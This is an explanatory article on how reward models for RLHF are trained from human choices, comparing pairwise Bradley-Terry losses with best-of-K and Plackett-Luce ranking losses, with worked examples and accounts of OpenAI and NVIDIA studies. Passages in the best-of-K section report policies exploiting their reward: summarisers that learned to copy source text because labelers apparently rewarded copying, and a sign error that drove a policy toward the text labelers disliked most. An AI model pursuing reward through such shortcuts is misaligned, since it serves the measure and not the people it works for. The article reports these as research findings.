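# Pairwise and Best-of-K Losses for Training Language-Model Reward Models

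## How a reward model learns from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward results that people can recognize but cannot easily define. A language model continues a text, called the prompt, with a response, which it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so every prompt x has its own distribution over whole responses y, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. To improve a policy, they need a number for each response, high for good ones and low for bad ones. No ordinary program computes that number for a task like writing a good summary, so RLHF uses a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r(x, y).

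A reward model learns to judge quality from people, but asking them to score responses directly works poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that in early experiments, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, while on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Labelers therefore choose the better of two responses or the best of several, and the two formats lead to different training losses.

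### Three steps from choices to a policy

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a procedure that works with four responses at a time. They applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks, two of which involved continuing a story in a given style and two summarizing text.

In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", labelers picked the best of four responses that the starting model generated for each prompt. They judged several responses per prompt to make better use of the time spent reading it. The style tasks used about 5,000 of these choices, and the summarization tasks used 60,000.

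The team then built the reward model from a copy of the language model with a new final layer, a randomly initialized linear function that turns the network's internal representation of the text into one number. Training adjusted the network to make its scores agree with the labelers' choices as closely as possible. The team went through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is still the most common practice.

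In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) shifts probability toward responses that score well. The policy does not train on the raw score, however. Writing π for the policy in training and ρ for the model it started from, the quantity it learns to raise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

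The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model has seen, for which the model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

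For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting human choices among the policy's responses as it changed, and repeatedly refitted the reward model. Other projects vary the first step. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes OpenAI's later InstructGPT as having the labeler rank all K responses from best to worst.

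The middle step is difficult because labelers disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues answered the four-way questions themselves, for sentiment and for one of the summarization tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. No set of scores can reproduce every choice in data like that. A reward model can at best give each possible choice a sensible probability, which requires a rule for turning scores into probabilities.

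### The Luce choice rule

Nearly all reward models use the same rule. Take the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divide by the total:

P(i chosen from K responses) = exp(r_i) / ( exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K) )

This function of the scores is the softmax. As an assumption about how people choose, it is the Luce choice rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. With two responses it is the Bradley-Terry model, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_1) gives it a simpler look:

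P(1 beats 2) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)) ) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with zero mapped to one half. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Suppose that four responses to one prompt have rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Chance of being chosen as best of four |
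|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

A labeler who follows the rule passes over the highest-reward response more than a third of the time. If the labeler sees only responses 1 and 2, response 1 wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731. This is higher than 0.644 because two rivals are gone, but the odds between the two responses are unchanged. Both 0.644 to 0.237 and 0.731 to 0.269 are about 2.72 to 1, or e to the power of the reward gap. The odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Because of IIA, choices from pairs and choices from larger sets can both be used to estimate the same rewards. Whether human choices satisfy IIA is disputed.

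Luce started from something very close to it in 1959. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) states his choice axiom this way: the chance of choosing i from a smaller set equals the chance of choosing i from the full set, divided by the chance that the choice from the full set falls in the smaller one. In the example, this gives 0.644 / (0.644 + 0.237) = 0.731. If choice probabilities obey the axiom, each option has a positive strength, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that strength. The reward is the logarithm of the strength.

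Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the two-option case in the late 1920s to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Robin Plackett introduced the version for full rankings in 1975. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit. Daniel McFadden developed it for decisions such as which occupation to take or how to travel, and by his own account in Access Magazine, he drew on the psychologists' work, including Luce's.

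### Where the softmax comes from

An axiom about probabilities says little about what goes on when a labeler chooses. There is a second route to the same formula which does, and it shows more plainly what a reward model takes for granted. Suppose response i has a latent reward r_i, a value that nobody observes, and that the labeler's impression of the response is

u_i = r_i + e_i

where e_i is a random error. The labeler picks the response with the highest u. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a draw no larger than t is exp(−exp(−t)).

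Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets from here to the softmax by turning a contest among K responses into a duel. Response 1 wins if its u exceeds that of its best rival. Since the errors are independent, the chance that every rival comes in at or below t is the product of the separate chances:

exp(−exp(r_2 − t)) × … × exp(−exp(r_K − t)) = exp(−S exp(−t)), with S = exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_K)

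The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution, moved along by log S. The best of the rivals therefore behaves just like one response whose latent reward is log S. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid, so response 1 wins with probability

σ(r_1 − log S) = exp(r_1) / ( exp(r_1) + S )

which is the Luce rule. In the running example S is 4.086 and log S is 1.408. Response 1, with its reward of 2, has a lead of 0.592 over its composite rival, and σ(0.592) is 0.644.

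The noise in human choices can represent differences between labelers or changes in a single labeler's judgment from hour to hour. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the first case, in which every response has a fixed value, each labeler adds a personal bias to it, and chance determines which labeler gets the question. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the two cases are formally equivalent, since one person who draws a fresh set of tastes for each choice produces the same statistics as a population of people with fixed and differing tastes.

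On either reading the assumption is fairly strong. Independence means that a labeler who overrates one response is no more likely to overrate another, even if the two are nearly word for word the same. A common noise scale (the spread of the errors, equal to one in the formulas above) means that labelers' errors are as widely spread for a legal question as for a limerick. The Gumbel shape looks like the most arbitrary part. Its usual defense, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh, is based on perception. If an impression is the strongest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends toward the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. If it is their average, its distribution tends toward the normal curve, and comparisons then follow the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The choice between the two models hardly matters for pairs, since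 they usually give very similar fits.

The shape of the error distribution matters more for larger sets than for pairs. McFadden reports that independent and identically distributed errors yield the Luce rule only if they follow the Gumbel distribution (which he calls the Weibull, a name now used for a different distribution). A choice between two responses depends on the errors only through their difference. Reversing the Gumbel distribution left to right, so that its long tail points toward underrating, leaves the distribution of that difference unchanged. In the running example, every pairwise probability stays the same, but the chance that response 1 wins among four rises from 0.644 to 0.700. A labeler can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly on pairs and still depart from the Luce rule on sets of four.

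### Three losses

Once a rule gives each possible choice a probability, training uses a loss to measure how badly the current scores predict the choices people made. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a single choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.693 if it was 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

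For a pair in which w won and l lost, this gives the pairwise loss:

L_pair = −log σ(r_w − r_l) = log( 1 + exp(r_l − r_w) )

Both forms appear in the literature, and Lambert shows they are equivalent. He also describes reward models trained this way as the most common kind.

For a choice b out of K responses, the best-of-K loss is

L_best = −log( exp(r_b) / ( exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K) ) ) = −r_b + log( exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K) )

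Ziegler and colleagues used this loss with K = 4, though their paper prints it without the minus sign. When K = 2, the sum has two terms, exp(r_w) and exp(r_l). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_w) gives −log( 1 / (1 + exp(r_l − r_w)) ), which is the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss is therefore the smallest case of the best-of-K loss and needs no separate theory.

A full ranking carries more than a choice of the best, and the Plackett-Luce model extends the Luce rule to it by repetition. The labeler picks the best of K, sets it aside, picks the best of the remaining K − 1, and continues until one response is left. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the ranking loss adds up the cross-entropy of each pick:

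L_rank = −log( exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)) ) − log( exp(r_2) / (exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_K)) ) − … − log( exp(r_{K−1}) / (exp(r_{K−1}) + exp(r_K)) )

The first term of the Plackett-Luce ranking loss is the best-of-K loss, so a best-of-K choice is a ranking that stops after the first step and leaves the other responses unordered. Stopping there is consistent with the full ranking model. In *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, Hunter (2004) shows that the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings that put a given item first sum to the Luce probability of choosing that item. He also proves that the probability that one item ranks above another does not depend on how many other items are in the ranking. In the example, response 1 therefore outranks response 2 with probability 0.731 whether the list contains two responses or four.

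If the labelers' answers follow the order of the rewards, the pairwise loss for response 1 over response 2 is 0.313, and the best-of-four loss for response 1 is 0.440. For the whole ranking, the three picks have probabilities 0.644, 0.665 and 0.731, so the ranking loss is 0.440 + 0.408 + 0.313 = 1.161. Each loss is for a different event, so their sizes don't show which format is better. If a labeler instead names response 4 as the best of four, the best-of-four loss rises to 3.440.

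Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, using the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score. For a best-of-K choice, this slope is the response's predicted probability, minus one if the labeler chose that response. If the labeler chooses response 1 from the four, the slope pushes its score up by an amount proportional to 0.356 and pushes the others down in proportion to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The rejected response with the highest predicted probability always gets the strongest downward push. If the labeler instead compares only responses 1 and 2 and chooses response 1, the upward and downward pushes are both proportional to 0.269. A network shares its weights between responses, so the actual scores will not move in quite these proportions.

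### What the choices leave open

In both cases the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly, so human choices can change the differences between the rewards for a prompt but don't push their overall level up or down. Adding a constant c to every reward for one prompt multiplies each exponential in that prompt's loss by exp(c), in both numerator and denominator. The factor cancels in the pairwise loss, in the best-of-K loss and in every term of the ranking loss. Rewards of 102, 101, 100 and 99 therefore give the same probabilities in the table as 2, 1, 0 and −1. Hunter makes the same point about strengths. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the likelihood unchanged, and he removes this ambiguity by requiring the strengths to sum to one.

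Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. A single network scores all prompts, and its training produces some constant for each, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot correct that constant. Comparisons across prompts could, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them. In principle, the constant does not affect which policy is best, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes every policy's expected reward on that prompt equally. Multiplying the rewards changes both the choice probabilities and the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

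Supporters of pairwise comparisons say that pairs are the simplest to judge and fit, and that under the Luce rule they identify the same rewards as larger sets. Supporters of best-of-K choices say that a labeler who has already read the prompt can provide more information by judging several responses, provided the loss treats the choice as a whole. Critics of both losses doubt the Luce rule. If people do not choose according to it, neither format can be relied on to recover the rewards the model is meant to learn.

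## The case for training on pairs

Comparing pairs is simple for labelers, who read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. They don't have to decide what a score of seven means, or keep four similar responses in mind while choosing among them. The loss is also simple, and it works with any other judgment that ranks one response above another. Researchers have trained deep networks this way since 2017, first on video and then on text.

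### Pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used pairs of clips to teach simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and picked the one with the better behavior. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human labelers used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. This was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks without access to the true reward.

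The reward model scored each moment of a clip. Christiano and colleagues added up the scores for each of two clips and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. They report that in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and that comparisons were equally useful for learning. This finding favors comparisons over numerical scores, but it doesn't show whether comparing two clips is better than comparing four.

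Their contractors could also rate two clips equally good or say they could not compare them. The team discarded the incomparable pairs and recorded a tie as half a win for each clip, which the pairwise loss can handle without changing the reward model.

### One training step

Take responses 1 and 3 from the running example, and suppose the reward model currently gives them scores of 2 and 0. The labeler has preferred response 1. The network scores each response separately, and the training program subtracts the loser's score from the winner's:

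d = r_w − r_l = 2 − 0 = 2

The model therefore gave the labeler's answer a probability of σ(2) = 0.881, and the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is

dL/dd = −exp(−d) / ( 1 + exp(−d) ) = −( 1 − σ(d) )

Here 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler did not choose, in this case 0.119. Since d rises with the winner's score and falls with the loser's, the step pushes response 1's score up and response 3's down, both in proportion to 0.119. If the labeler had preferred response 3, d would be −2, the loss 2.127 and the push 0.881, more than seven times as strong. If the labeler had declared a tie, the push would be 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381 and would bring the two scores closer together.

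*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as a form of hard-example mining, because pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect. It also wrongly claims that the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar. The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order.

Labeling mistakes can therefore do real damage. If a tired contractor clicks on the wrong clip in an obvious case, the loss treats the click as a very informative surprise. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, since people make some errors however large the difference in quality. The probability of the recorded answer then becomes 0.05 + 0.9 σ(d), which never falls below 0.05. The push changes as follows:

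| Winner's score minus loser's | Push, plain pairwise loss | Push, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.043 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With this allowance, an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction has little effect, because the labeler probably made a mistake. The language-model losses below do not include the allowance.

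Training changes the scores by changing the network's weights. The change in the weights is the push multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two scores. For the final linear layer, that is the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If the responses differ by one word, their representations may be nearly the same, and the pair will barely change that layer's weights even when the model ranks it wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this effect and proposes a normalization, NormBT, to improve learning from pairs with fine differences.

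The loss is still simple to implement. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert writes it as a single line of code and says that preparing and loading the data is harder.

### Pairs of summaries

A year after OpenAI's work with best-of-four choices, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to pairs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. The labeler then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss used only which summary they preferred.

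Stiennon and colleagues do not explain why they moved from four responses to two when they describe their data collection. The two changes they list for improving data quality are sending comparisons to labelers in large batches between rounds of training and staying in close contact with the labelers. They defend using comparisons rather than numerical ratings in a footnote, but do not discuss there how many responses to compare.

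The higher agreement rate reported for pairs is no evidence that people judge them more reliably. Researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had agreed about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses. But chance alone gives 50% agreement on pairs and 25% on fours, and equally careful labelers will agree less often on the larger set. For example, if two labelers follow the Luce rule with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four responses, they will name the same best response 48% of the time and agree 72% of the time on pairs, averaged over all six.

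Some pairs are also much harder to judge than others. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers and the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers and the easiest comparisons. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, labelers will see more of these hard pairs.

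The better-supported advantage is that the loss works with comparisons from almost any source. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the people who had written the posts. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Lambert notes that when annotators give graded ratings, developers most commonly keep the direction of the preference and discard its strength. He also describes pairs made from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, which need no judgment of taste. A best-of-K choice can supply K − 1 pairs, one for each response the winner beat.

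People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with pairwise feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Reward-model accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data. The study did not test best-of-four, so these results show only that pairs were sufficient for the task.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

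For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the pairwise loss but had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, in order to collect comparisons faster (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results, so ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. Labelers could rank two responses as tied, and the team dropped those pairs from training.

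This design gives up the short, easy question, so the only argument for it is the loss. It also created a problem that separately collected pairs do not have. A network learns from batches, which are groups of examples whose gradients are combined before each weight update. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 from the running example gives six pairs, which usually land in different batches after shuffling. Response 1 is in three of those pairs, so the network trains on the same text three separate times. In a ranking of nine, each response can come up eight times. This repetition has the same effect as going through the data more than once. The network begins to memorize particular responses, and its predictions for new ones get worse.

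The remedy was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The loss for a prompt with K responses is then

L(x) = ( 2 / (K(K − 1)) ) × the sum of −log σ(r_i − r_j) over all pairs in which i ranks above j

For the four responses, the training program first obtains the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Three of the six pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, so the six losses add up to 1.242 and average 0.207. Before averaging, the combined pushes are as follows:

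| Response | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Combined push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +0.436 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.119 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −0.436 |

Response 2 receives an upward push of 0.269 for beating response 3 and an equal downward push for losing to response 1. If both pairs are in the same batch, the two pushes cancel before the weights are updated. If the pairs are shuffled, the network might make one adjustment early in training and the opposite one much later.

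Grouping also saves computation, since the network scores each response only once. Processing the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses separately would take 72 passes through the network instead of nine. Ouyang and colleagues report that with grouping, the model no longer overfitted and predicted held-out comparisons much better.

Dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss, as Lambert explains. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would contribute 36 terms and a prompt with four would contribute six, so the longer ranking would count six times as much. With it, each pair gets a weight of 1/36 in a ranking of nine and 1/6 in a ranking of four. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, but each prompt had the same total weight in the loss.

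The final reward model had six billion parameters. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, about the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. People preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result did a lot for the reputation of the pairwise loss, although the other steps of InstructGPT's training also contributed to the result.

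### The objection from dependence

The pairwise loss treats the six comparisons from a ranking of four responses as independent, although some of them determine others. If a labeler puts response 1 above response 2 and response 2 above response 3, then response 1 must be above response 3. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, but only 24 correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1.

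The errors are also correlated. If the labeler misreads response 4 and ranks it first when it should be last, three pairs are wrong. Putting the pairs in the same batch and dividing by their number limits the prompt's influence, but half of its pairs are still wrong. Treating the six pairs as independent judgments would understate the uncertainty of the rewards.

Dependence between pairs from the same ranking makes the estimated rewards less precise, but they still converge on the right values as the number of prompts grows, provided the labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, each pair taken alone obeys the Bradley-Terry model, however long the ranking it came from. At the true rewards, the gradient of each pair's loss therefore averages to zero over many labelers. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other, so the total gradient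 from all six pairs in a ranking of four responses also averages to zero at the true rewards.

I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it is a claim about large samples.

It does not prevent the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw, which came from training a large network on a limited set of responses. Their batching was a practical answer to that problem.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

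Most recent papers that state their loss use the pairwise one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 natural languages. Each pair contains responses from two different models. Three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three grades that agreed most, discarded the pair if these differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. It did not train reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero.

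Wang and colleagues trained their standard reward models with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss because earlier work had found it better than two other pairwise losses, the plain Bradley-Terry loss and a version with a margin. Their best models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which test whether a model can pick the better response. These scores were roughly ten points above the best previously reported for reward models. Much of the gain came from the data, since the same starting model scored at least five points lower on RM-Bench when the team trained it on older datasets.

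*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses the pairwise Bradley-Terry objective to train a reward model built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and finds that one pass over the data works best. The reward model is used in the first of several reinforcement learning stages. Later stages cover mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains its reward model on the same loss for two passes.

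The pairwise likelihood is also used to train generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) has a model write its reasoning about each response and then answer yes or no. Since the preference data contain no such reasoning, the method averages over the reasoning the model might produce and maximizes the Bradley-Terry probability of the human choice. Wang and colleagues' generative models, trained by another method, scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, somewhat higher than their standard models. Each judgment took more than 100 times as much computation, a serious drawback in RLHF, where the reward model must score many responses.

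Losses on larger sets are still used as variants. Lambert gives the example of the Starling models, whose developers used a K-wise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model. The recent papers cover only published methods and contain little information about what the largest developers do privately.

The available data is also a big reason the pairwise loss is popular. HelpSteer3-Preference has only two responses per prompt, so a team training on it has no choice to make between the pairwise and best-of-K losses. The choice arises only when someone has paid labelers to read three or more responses to the same prompt.

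## The case for training on the best of several responses

A labeler who compares two summaries of a news article must first read the article. Judging a third and fourth summary then takes little extra time. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason in 2019 for showing labelers four responses instead of two, and it is still the main practical argument for larger sets.

This saves more time when the prompt is long compared with the responses. In the 2019 summarization tasks, the source text had up to 500 tokens and each summary up to 75, so a full-length source was longer than all four summaries together. In the style tasks, the excerpt had 32 to 64 tokens and each continuation at most 24, so labelers saved little time by reading the excerpt only once. The saving is even smaller when a chatbot answers a one-line question with a page of text.

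The same argument applies to rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that ranking five responses is faster than labeling all ten pairs separately. It gives no timings, but the claim is plausible because each response appears in four of the ten pairs, so a labeler would have to return to it repeatedly.

### The 2019 experiment

OpenAI's experiment is still a clean example of best-of-K training on human choices, although its version of GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the company's next summarization project returned to pairwise comparisons.

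Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) adds details from OpenAI's released code. The reward model produces a number at every token, but the code uses only the last one, which is based on the whole response. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls to zero over the single pass through the data. Hugging Face's rewritten version produced learning curves that closely matched OpenAI's on the style tasks.

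The 2019 loss is printed without its minus sign, so minimizing it as written would train the reward model to give the chosen response the lowest score. The code evidently had the right sign, since people liked the policies it produced. A sign error did occur elsewhere in the code during the project. It flipped both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy stayed fluent while learning to write what labelers liked least. Labelers had been told to reject sexually explicit text, so the model was writing only that by the time the team woke up the next morning.

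Before using human labelers, Ziegler and colleagues tested the method with a simulated one, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that always chose the most positive of four continuations. A policy trained using 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did almost as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Best-of-four choices can therefore contain enough information to learn a usable reward, at least when the labeler never makes a mistake.

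With human labelers, 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. People preferred the trained policy's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. Policies trained on 20,000 choices did only slightly better. For sentiment, people preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on the classifier's scores 77% of the time.

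The summarization results require more careful interpretation. The table gives the share of source texts for which at least two of three labelers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 choices.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

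A small model beat human writers a suspiciously high 96% of the time, and it had learned to copy. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles came straight from the source. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" because they copied but still skipped greetings and other preamble.

Copying kept most of the policy's summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with eight and 19 for the supervised model. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy can't fully explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test, because checking whether text is copied is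 much easier than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful.

The reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, as the loss trained it to do. A reward model trained with a pairwise loss would have learned the same habit from the same people. The team trained no reward model on separately collected pairs, so the results don't show whether four-way choices helped or hurt.

### How often people agreed on the best of four

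To measure agreement, the team had five labelers answer 5% of the questions. Two authors then answered a sample of them. The rates below are the chance that two people chose the same response.

| Who answered | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers. The appendix, the source of this table, gives them as the agreement between pairs of labelers. The appendix is probably right, since it reports all the rates together with their margins of error.

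Labelers' agreement was only 17% of the way from chance to perfect on sentiment and 28% on summaries. The authors' agreement was nearly halfway on both. Because the authors answered the same questions, much of the labelers' disagreement must have come from the labelers themselves rather than from responses too similar in quality to separate.

Even the authors disagreed with each other on about four questions in ten. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the kind of judgment involved. A person may have a clear view on whether a summary is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and complete. But all four summaries usually had faults. One might leave out the main point and another might get a name wrong, so the labeler had to decide which fault was worse. Two careful people can weigh the faults differently, and the same person may weigh them differently an hour later.

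This also made it hard to tell an honest labeler from a careless one. Averaging more labels would reduce the noise but would not solve that problem. The paper suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that both problems are real.

Most of this also applies to pairs. In a larger set, the two best responses are more likely to be close in quality, but there are also more bad responses that a labeler can quickly reject.

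Labelers in an earlier version of the project had rated responses from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but good labelers often used the scale differently, so the team had to normalize their ratings. If most scores were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those numbers. The ratings also drifted during training as labelers adjusted their standards to the changing policy. Asking labelers to choose the best of four responses removes the scale, so a generous labeler and a harsh one who rank the responses alike will make the same choice. Someone who always clicks the first response will match the others only about a quarter of the time.

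### Where the loss pushes

Sharing the reading across comparisons is a reason to ask labelers for the best of several responses, whichever loss the team then uses. Once a labeler has chosen one response out of four, the team can still split that choice into three pairs, the winner against each loser, and train on those with a pairwise loss. The case for the best-of-K loss therefore also depends on whether it makes better use of the same choice.

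In the running example, the four responses currently score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the labeler chooses response 2, which has a score of 1. The best-of-four loss pushes each loser's score down by its predicted chance of being chosen from all four. A pairwise loss compares each loser with response 2 separately and pushes the loser's score down by its predicted chance of beating response 2.

| Response | Best-of-four loss | Three separate pairs |
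|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.644 | −0.731 |
| 2 (chosen) | +0.763 | +1.119 |
| 3 | −0.087 | −0.269 |
| 4 | −0.032 | −0.119 |

The pairwise loss pushes harder in total, but mostly because of its scale. Dividing it by three would make its total push the smaller one, and the Adam optimizer that Ziegler and colleagues used largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size. How each loss divides its push among the losing responses matters more. The best-of-four loss puts 84% of its downward push on response 1, the strongest rival, compared with 65% for the pairwise loss.

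Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive the general formula. They work with recommender systems and build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO uses β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) as the reward of a response and puts it straight into the pairwise loss, so that training on the choices changes the policy directly. Chen and colleagues replace the pairwise loss with a softmax over one item the user chose and several the user did not. For a chosen response b and a loser j, the size of the downward push on the loser's reward is

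push on j = ( 1 − P(b) ) × exp(r_j) / ( sum of exp(r) over all the losers )

The first factor is the losers' combined probability under the model, here 0.763, and it sets the total downward push on their scores. The second factor divides this total among the losers, and response 1 gets 7.389 / (7.389 + 1 + 0.368) = 0.844 of it. A loser with a low score gets almost none, because the model already gives it a low probability of being chosen.

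This focus develops only as the model learns. Before training, when all four scores are about equal, both losses divide the push equally among the three losers. The difference between the losses also grows with the number of responses. If the labeler saw 16 more responses as weak as response 4 and still chose response 2, the pairwise loss would put only 24% of its push on response 1, while the softmax loss would still put 50% there. Most of the pairwise loss's push would go to responses that the model already ranks below the winner.

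If the labelers follow the Luce rule, IIA ensures that both losses lead to the same rewards with enough data, but the rewards can differ a good deal with the limited data a team has.

### When the strongest rival should have won

Focusing on the strongest rival is useful because the policy is later trained to produce high-scoring responses. If the reward model overrates response 1, the policy will learn to produce responses like it, which people will like less than their scores suggest. A mistake about whether response 3 is better than response 4 matters less, because a good policy will rarely write either. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating on strong rivals, or "hard negatives", makes the reward model better at telling strong candidates apart.

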